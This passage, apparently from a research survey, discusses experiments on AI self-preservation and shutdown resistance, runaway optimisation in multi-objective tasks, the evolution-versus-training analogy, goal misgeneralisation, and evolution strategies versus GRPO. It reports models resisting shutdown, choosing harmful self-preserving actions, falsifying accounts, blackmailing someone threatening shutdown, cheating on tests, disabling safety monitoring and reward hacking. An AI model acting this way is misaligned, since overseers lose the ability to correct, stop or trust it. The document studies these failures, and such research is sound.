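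Wording also affected single answers. Qwen3-8B's share of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the prompt stressed that its mission came first and that shutdown would make it useless. Stressing its value to society raised the share only to 14.6%.

Lu and colleagues also found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with self-preserving answers, and could change the model's choices by adding or subtracting that direction while it was writing. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the harmful share from 8.8% to 29.2% or lowered it to 3.1%. The effect was much smaller in the two other models they tried.

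### Instructions to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

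Rates of shutdown resistance changed sharply with the instructions. A request to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task left its resistance at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind added explanations to the strengthened shutdown request. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested when they explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they said the model would be shut down because a more capable system was replacing it, and that it would be wiped out. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this.

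Thorstad argues that such results are weak evidence about dangerous situations, because the models did no serious harm by continuing and the study used a single task. That is fair, but the need for such emphatic wording with Grok 4 is a practical problem whatever the cause, because an operator in a hurry may not think to explain which instruction has priority.

### Keeping a variable near its target

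A model that looks after itself should also stop eating when it has had enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on this in worlds without maps or rivals. At each step, the model receives a few numbers, the full history of its actions, and a separate reward for each objective, then replies with how much to consume. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps per task.

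In the simplest task, the model has to keep one bodily variable near a target. The variable changes by a random amount between −5 and +3 each step, so the model has to eat about one unit per step on average. Eating earns one point per unit, but once the variable is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of deviation. Both models mostly did this well.

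Adding a second variable caused trouble, even though the two were independent and food was unlimited. This was not a drive conflict, because serving one need did nothing to the other. Both models often began sensibly and then drove one variable far above its target. In another task, they had to divide ten units per step between two goals whose rewards shrank as the totals grew, and they often ended up serving only one goal. These are some of the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe:

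| Model and task | Slide began | What the model did | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 42 | Kept feeding variable B | B 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 8 | Fed B in bursts, then in growing amounts from step 31 | B 10,978 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 67, with B already 31 too high | Gave B five units at a time | B 131 above its target |
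| Claude 3.5 Haiku, shrinking rewards | Step 11 | Gave all ten units to A | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, shrinking rewards, with a hint to balance | Step 6 | Gave all ten units to B | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

In these runs, the models' actions conflicted with the rewards as well as the targets. Near the end of the second run, GPT-4o mini ate 325 units in a single step, which earned it 325 points and lost it about 110,000. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's run, the last ten units for A earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if they had gone to B.

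The hint to balance the two goals improved performance but did not prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, also report that models usually did not recover once they had started to run away. Some runs stayed balanced to the end, but the researchers chose failures to illustrate the patterns and gave no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models, which may well do better on such a simple task.

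One possible cause is that the model copies its own recent behaviour. If the history shows "0, 5" several times in a row, "0, 5" is a likely continuation of the text, whatever the variables' current values. GPT-4o mini did something similar in a harvesting task, where it repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 although more food was available. Training on summed rewards may also favour serving one goal, as it did for the forager with a fixed reward per unit of food and water. The current numbers are enough to solve these tasks, so researchers could separate the two causes by hiding the history, which should stop the copying but not a learned preference for a single goal.

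### Four explanations of self-preservation

There are at least four explanations for why a language model might act to keep itself running, and they predict different results when researchers change the prompt:

| Explanation | New framing, same rules | Higher stakes for the model | Clear instruction to accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| It imitates human text | Behaviour follows the kind of story the prompt resembles | More resistance if the story becomes more desperate | Depends on the character it is playing |
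| It obeys the task as worded | Little change | Little change | Resistance ends |
| Reinforcement learning has made it persistent | Little change while a task is unfinished | Little change, unless the task also becomes more important | Resistance falls, but may not end |
| It has a stable drive to survive | Little change | More resistance | Resistance continues, perhaps covertly |

Obedience explains the shutdown tests best. The models had an instruction to finish the problems, and most of their resistance to shutdown disappeared once another instruction clearly took priority. Obedience also fits the donations in the Energy Society. But it can't explain why models falsified accounts they were supposed to report, or why GPT-4o attacked its neighbour when it had no task.

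Imitation could explain both behaviors, since fiction is full of starving rivals and employees who falsify accounts. It also fits GPT-4o's response to the word "game" and the gap between public and secret answers. But human text contains every kind of character, so imitation can explain almost any result after the fact. To test this explanation, researchers would have to predict from the style of a prompt how a model will behave.

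Reinforcement learning may plausibly have taught these models to persist, because it rewards them for finishing tasks, and a model that stops early usually gets no reward. This would explain why Grok 4 kept going after a plain request to allow shutdown, and why the prompt stressing the mission had the largest effect on Qwen3-8B. However, that prompt also dwelt on the horror of being switched off, so the mission alone may not account for the effect. Lu and colleagues mention the reinforcement learning explanation but didn't test it. The most direct test would give the same prompts to one model before and after reinforcement learning.

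The evidence for a stable drive is weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the "game" sentence, but each condition had only about six trials, and the same model walked into poison. The internal direction in Qwen3-8B shows that something inside the model affects these choices, but it could equally be the model's representation of a character who wants to survive.

In work at Anthropic in 2026, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, internal activity associated with desperation helped cause a model to blackmail a person who threatened to shut it down. The same kind of activity helped cause a model to cheat when it repeatedly failed software tests, even though its survival was not at stake. Some apparent self-preservation may therefore be a general response to pressure.

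Such questions are no easier to settle outside controlled experiments. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and had said it had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

Better controls could rule out some of the explanations. One would be to threaten a model with shutdown after it has finished its task, when a survival drive would still give it a reason to resist but persistence would not. Another would be to threaten an unrelated model instead. A survival drive would then give the tested model no reason to cheat, though a story about a desperate employee might still lead it to do so. A third would be to give the financial manager the same losses but guarantee its job, so that the threat of dismissal could not explain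 any faked profits.

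## Evolution and neural-network training compared

Evolution is the only process known to have produced strong drives to survive, so researchers have long argued about what it implies for neural-network training. Simulated evolution and training both favour whatever raises a measured score, regardless of what the designer intended. As a result, simulated creatures fell over instead of walking, and language models tampered with their tests.

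Both processes also sample a limited range of environments. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of them, both get the same score, and the agent may acquire whichever is easier to find. The Khepera robot came to seek a lamp this way.

### Differences that affect drives

A genetic algorithm scores a forager's whole life with a single number. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this discards the record of what the agent did at each step, which reinforcement learning uses. One advantage of a single score is that selection could favour the Khepera's recharging habit even though the robot never connected charging with its score, whereas a learner has to make that connection somehow.

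The contrast is weaker for language models. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives every word of an answer the same credit. When a correct solution includes a pointless detour, GRPO therefore reinforces the detour too. But GRPO still judges one answer at a time, so it can miss whether a model's answer to a question fits its separate answer about whether it knows, an example given in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). An evolutionary method scores the whole model, so it can reward the match between the two.

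Animal brains also form differently from trained networks. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each one. It can only build a brain that learns, and supply hunger, pain and other signals for that brain to learn from. Gradient training adjusts every weight of the finished network, so it doesn't have to work through inherited drives. Evolved agents can resemble either case. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited an evaluation network and learned from it, much as animals learn from hunger and pain. The Khepera's genome specified its whole controller, so its evolution was closer to training in this respect.

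Most animals' learning is also lost when they die, but engineers can avoid this loss when training neural networks. In population-based training, which Bai and colleagues describe, a network that performs badly copies the weights and learning settings of a better one.

Evolved controllers usually start out random, so any goals they have must come from selection. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, which is full of characters who want things, so a little reward may bring out a complicated goal that an evolving population would take a very long time to reach. It may also bring out behaviour that was never rewarded, as when models that had learned to hack programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

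Finally, a forager that runs out of energy can't score any more, so staying alive helps with almost any fitness function. A language model's weights carry over to the next attempt even if one attempt at a task ends early, so training never has to reward the model for maintaining a body or for surviving after the task is done.

### The argument from human evolution

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which used human evolution to illustrate how training could produce an agent with goals of its own. The usual form of the argument is:

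1. Selection favoured people who left more descendants.
2. It did not produce people who try to leave as many descendants as possible. It produced people who pursue food, sex and status, because these pursuits led to descendants at the time.
3. Contraception and artificial sweeteners have since separated the pursuits from reproduction, and people have kept the pursuits.
4. Training also selects for results, so a model may come to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward, and continue when the two come apart.

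Sperm donation, for example, could give a man dozens of children with little effort, but most men who know this don't donate.

The human case shows that selection can produce goals other than the one it measures, but we can conclude that training is likely to do the same only if we also assume that training resembles evolution in the relevant ways.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities grow suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. Before culture, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on what they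 had learned. Pope argues that to repeat this jump, a developer would have to create an inner learner (the counterpart of the brain) whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process (the counterpart of evolution), and leave it unsupervised.

Pope also denies that modern humans are like a trained system in a new environment. A child born today learns from today's world, so ancient and modern people are the results of two separate training runs.

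That is less true of genomes than of brains. Selection shaped our taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and we still inherit that taste now that sugar is plentiful. A released model with fixed weights is like the genome, since its developers optimised it in one set of conditions and people use it in another. But its weights determine its behaviour directly, whereas genes influence adult behaviour through twenty years of learning. The human case therefore supports the claim that goals can outlast the conditions that favoured them, but it may lead us to overestimate how much a model's behaviour would change.

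*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults, so animals were passing on learned behavior long before humans existed. Culture alone may therefore not explain why only humans advanced so rapidly.

Steven Byrnes tried to defend the comparison by revising it. In his version, described in *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an imaginary designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. The comparison now depends on how long learners continue without correction, which was one of Pope's own conditions. An agent that works for days and builds on its own notes already partly meets this condition. Pope's argument therefore holds only to the extent that developers supervise their agents.

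Another reply questions whether evolution selected humans for reproduction at all. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and is not a fixed target. For example, selection favoured dark moths in sooty English cities and pale ones when the air cleared. Selection gave people desires for sex and children, a tendency to care for their children, and many other desires, all of which people still have. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had or wanted children. Family size has always depended on circumstances. Foragers, who have to carry their small children, tend to have fewer than farmers, and some foraging peoples killed or abandoned newborns they couldn't support. If humans have kept the goals that selection gave them, an AI trained towards one constant goal might keep it even more reliably.

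Defenders of the original argument answer that it requires only that a drive arose because of its effects and persists when those effects change. It doesn't need a single, constant target. They add that broad, ancient drives can lead to completely new behaviour, as when fear of death and concern for others led people to eradicate smallpox in the twentieth century. The two sides nearly agree on the weaker claim that drives can persist when their effects change, and disagree mainly about how far an agent's behaviour would depart from what its designer intended. The optimistic conclusion also requires the reward to measure the intended goal throughout training, and the many cases of reward hacking make that doubtful.

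*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure, and that there is no sign of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce. This argument relies on the number of descendants so far, but reliable contraception has been widespread for only two or three generations, and an agent with the wrong goal can score well for a long time before conditions change.

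Developers have one clear advantage over evolution, which is that they can directly reward any result they can measure. No animal can sense how many copies of its genes exist, so evolution had to rely on stand-ins such as sweetness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek had a simulation count the copies and used the count as a reward. In two simple worlds, their learners became better at surviving and reproducing than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. An agent rewarded directly for a result may still learn to pursue a stand-in, as has happened in experiments.

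### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this definition from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect in 2022. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct for every situation in training. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises three of the experiments:

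| Task | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | The coin was always at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere | Ran past obstacles to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always towards the upper right | The cheese was elsewhere | Went to the upper right |
| Keys that open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys, though half were useless |

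In the last task, the agent had come to treat keys, a means of opening chests, as something like an end. Every key was useful during training, so an agent that valued keys for themselves scored as well as one that counted the chests.

These results give some support to both sides of the argument about evolution. The agents did not pursue the coin or the cheese, although the reward had specified them correctly. But they kept doing what had earned reward in training, either running right or heading for a corner. Someone who looked at the training levels as well as the reward rule could have listed the likely mistakes in advance.

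The networks in these games were small and had no pretraining on text. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave an example with a language model. Their prompt contained worked arithmetic examples, each with at least one unknown whose value the model had to request. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still produced a needless question, such as "What's 6?" The example is harmless, but it shows that pretraining on text doesn't remove the problem.

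*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a possible remedy, which is to minimise the agent's largest regret across levels. Regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. Suppose a perfect score is 1 and the coin is at the right-hand end in 99 of 100 levels. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin on the remaining level averages 0.99, so training that maximises the average may stop there. But the agent's regret on that level is 1, the worst possible, so training that minimises the largest regret has to correct the habit of always running right.

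The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing methods that choose training levels by regret were also more robust than random selection, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. This remedy needs at least one level that separates the two goals, because if every coin is at the end, running right has no regret anywhere.

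### Changing the optimiser and keeping the network

All these comparisons change many things at once. Researchers can isolate one of them by fine-tuning the same pretrained language model with either reinforcement learning or an *evolution strategy*, which tries out random changes to the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with models of up to 8 billion weights. One update works like this:

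1. **Vary.** The program makes 30 versions of the model by adding a small random number to every weight.
2. **Test.** Each version answers questions, always choosing its most likely next word, and receives a reward.
3. **Standardise.** As in GRPO, the program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. **Combine.** It moves the original weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

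In symbols,

$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\varepsilon_i$ the random change in version $i$ before scaling, $Z_i$ its standardised reward, $N$ the number of versions and $\alpha$ the step size.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both 1.0, and four versions of it are made by adding a tenth of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their rewards are 8, 8, 4 and 4, which standardise to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average of the unscaled changes, weighted by these standardised rewards, is (1, 0), so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the new weights are 1.05 and 1.0. Only the first weight moved, because the second had no effect on the reward and its changes cancelled out.

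This only loosely resembles natural evolution, because no version survives and the next 30 all start from the same combined model. Ba and colleagues note that the average update follows the gradient of a smoothed reward (the reward averaged over small random changes to the weights). GRPO instead keeps one model and samples several answers from it. The comparison therefore tests how credit is assigned and provides no evidence about genomes, random starting controllers or bodies that can die.

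Studies conflict on whether evolution strategies or reinforcement learning produces more accurate models. Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, and the evolution strategy beat every reinforcement learning method on all seven models. One model with 3 billion weights reached 60.5%, against 43.8% for the best alternative. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by about 4 points or less, but once by 22. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the evolution strategy ahead on all four of their tasks when it ran for 300 updates. The ranking evidently depends on implementation details.

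Other researchers have reduced the computing resources the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses random changes with a simpler structure. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) tested a refinement on models with up to 14 billion weights.

**Reward hacking.** Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the question asks for a primary colour and the shortest answer is "Red", any three symbols score as well as "Red". Training with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy never did this, even without such a penalty, although its rewards were at least as high.

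One suggested reason is that GRPO picks words at random, so it will occasionally produce a symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. Another is that the evolution strategy rewards a group of similar models, so a trick that depends on exact weights does poorly in the altered versions.

This should protect only against fragile tricks. Many similar models could share an easy trick, such as a program that exits before its test runs. The experiment also covered only one task and one kind of hack, with four runs per setting. A stronger penalty stopped GRPO's hacking too. Selection by itself offers no protection, since evolved creatures and programs readily exploited their scores.

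*The Veto Variable* cites a theoretical result by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, where pursuing one reward reduces another. If an agent can choose any random mixture of behaviours, two rewards that rank behaviours differently can be safe from hacking only if one of them is constant. Safe pairs do exist if the possible behaviours are restricted enough. Changing the optimiser may change which hacks are found, but it doesn't fix the reward.

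**Random drift.** With 30 versions and billions of weights, the random changes don't cancel as neatly as they did in the example. Hoy and colleagues show that weights with no effect on the task take a random walk, whose squared length after $T$ updates of $d$ weights is about

$\alpha^2\,d\,T/N$

Their model had about 4 billion weights, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$. The formula gives a length of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and the measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's changes had lengths of only 1.0 and 1.8 at the same points in training. Nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was therefore random.

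This drift can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues found that under the evolution strategy, a model's performance on an older test of common sense fell by about 10% and was still falling after its performance on the new task had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. Hoy and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

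Cognizant, whose researchers developed the method, has since replied in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) that the loss is often temporary. In one case, accuracy on the same common-sense test fell by 8 points and then recovered almost completely. Using 256 versions instead of 30 nearly eliminated the average loss. So did pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update, which added 1–2% to the running time. GRPO also caused serious forgetting in some settings. Ba and colleagues agree that large changes in the weights need not cause forgetting, because only a small share of the changes affected performance.

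Ba and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy had an advantage in variety. After training on easy maths problems, GRPO usually improved a model's first answer, but in 15 of 18 comparisons it made the model less likely than before to find a correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. The evolution strategy improved all these measures on average, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) likewise argues that the method preserves a broader range of solutions. In Floreano's experiments, the variety left in a population helped it adapt when he moved the light. Whether a broader range of answers makes a language model easier to redirect is an open question.

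Cognizant plans to study next whether fine-tuning preserves or erodes behaviour that matters for safety. One useful experiment would be to train a copy of the same model with each method on the same hackable programming tasks, then compare how often the two copies lie or sabotage work elsewhere. If both hacked equally often but only one misbehaved more widely, the way each method assigns credit would be a likely cause.
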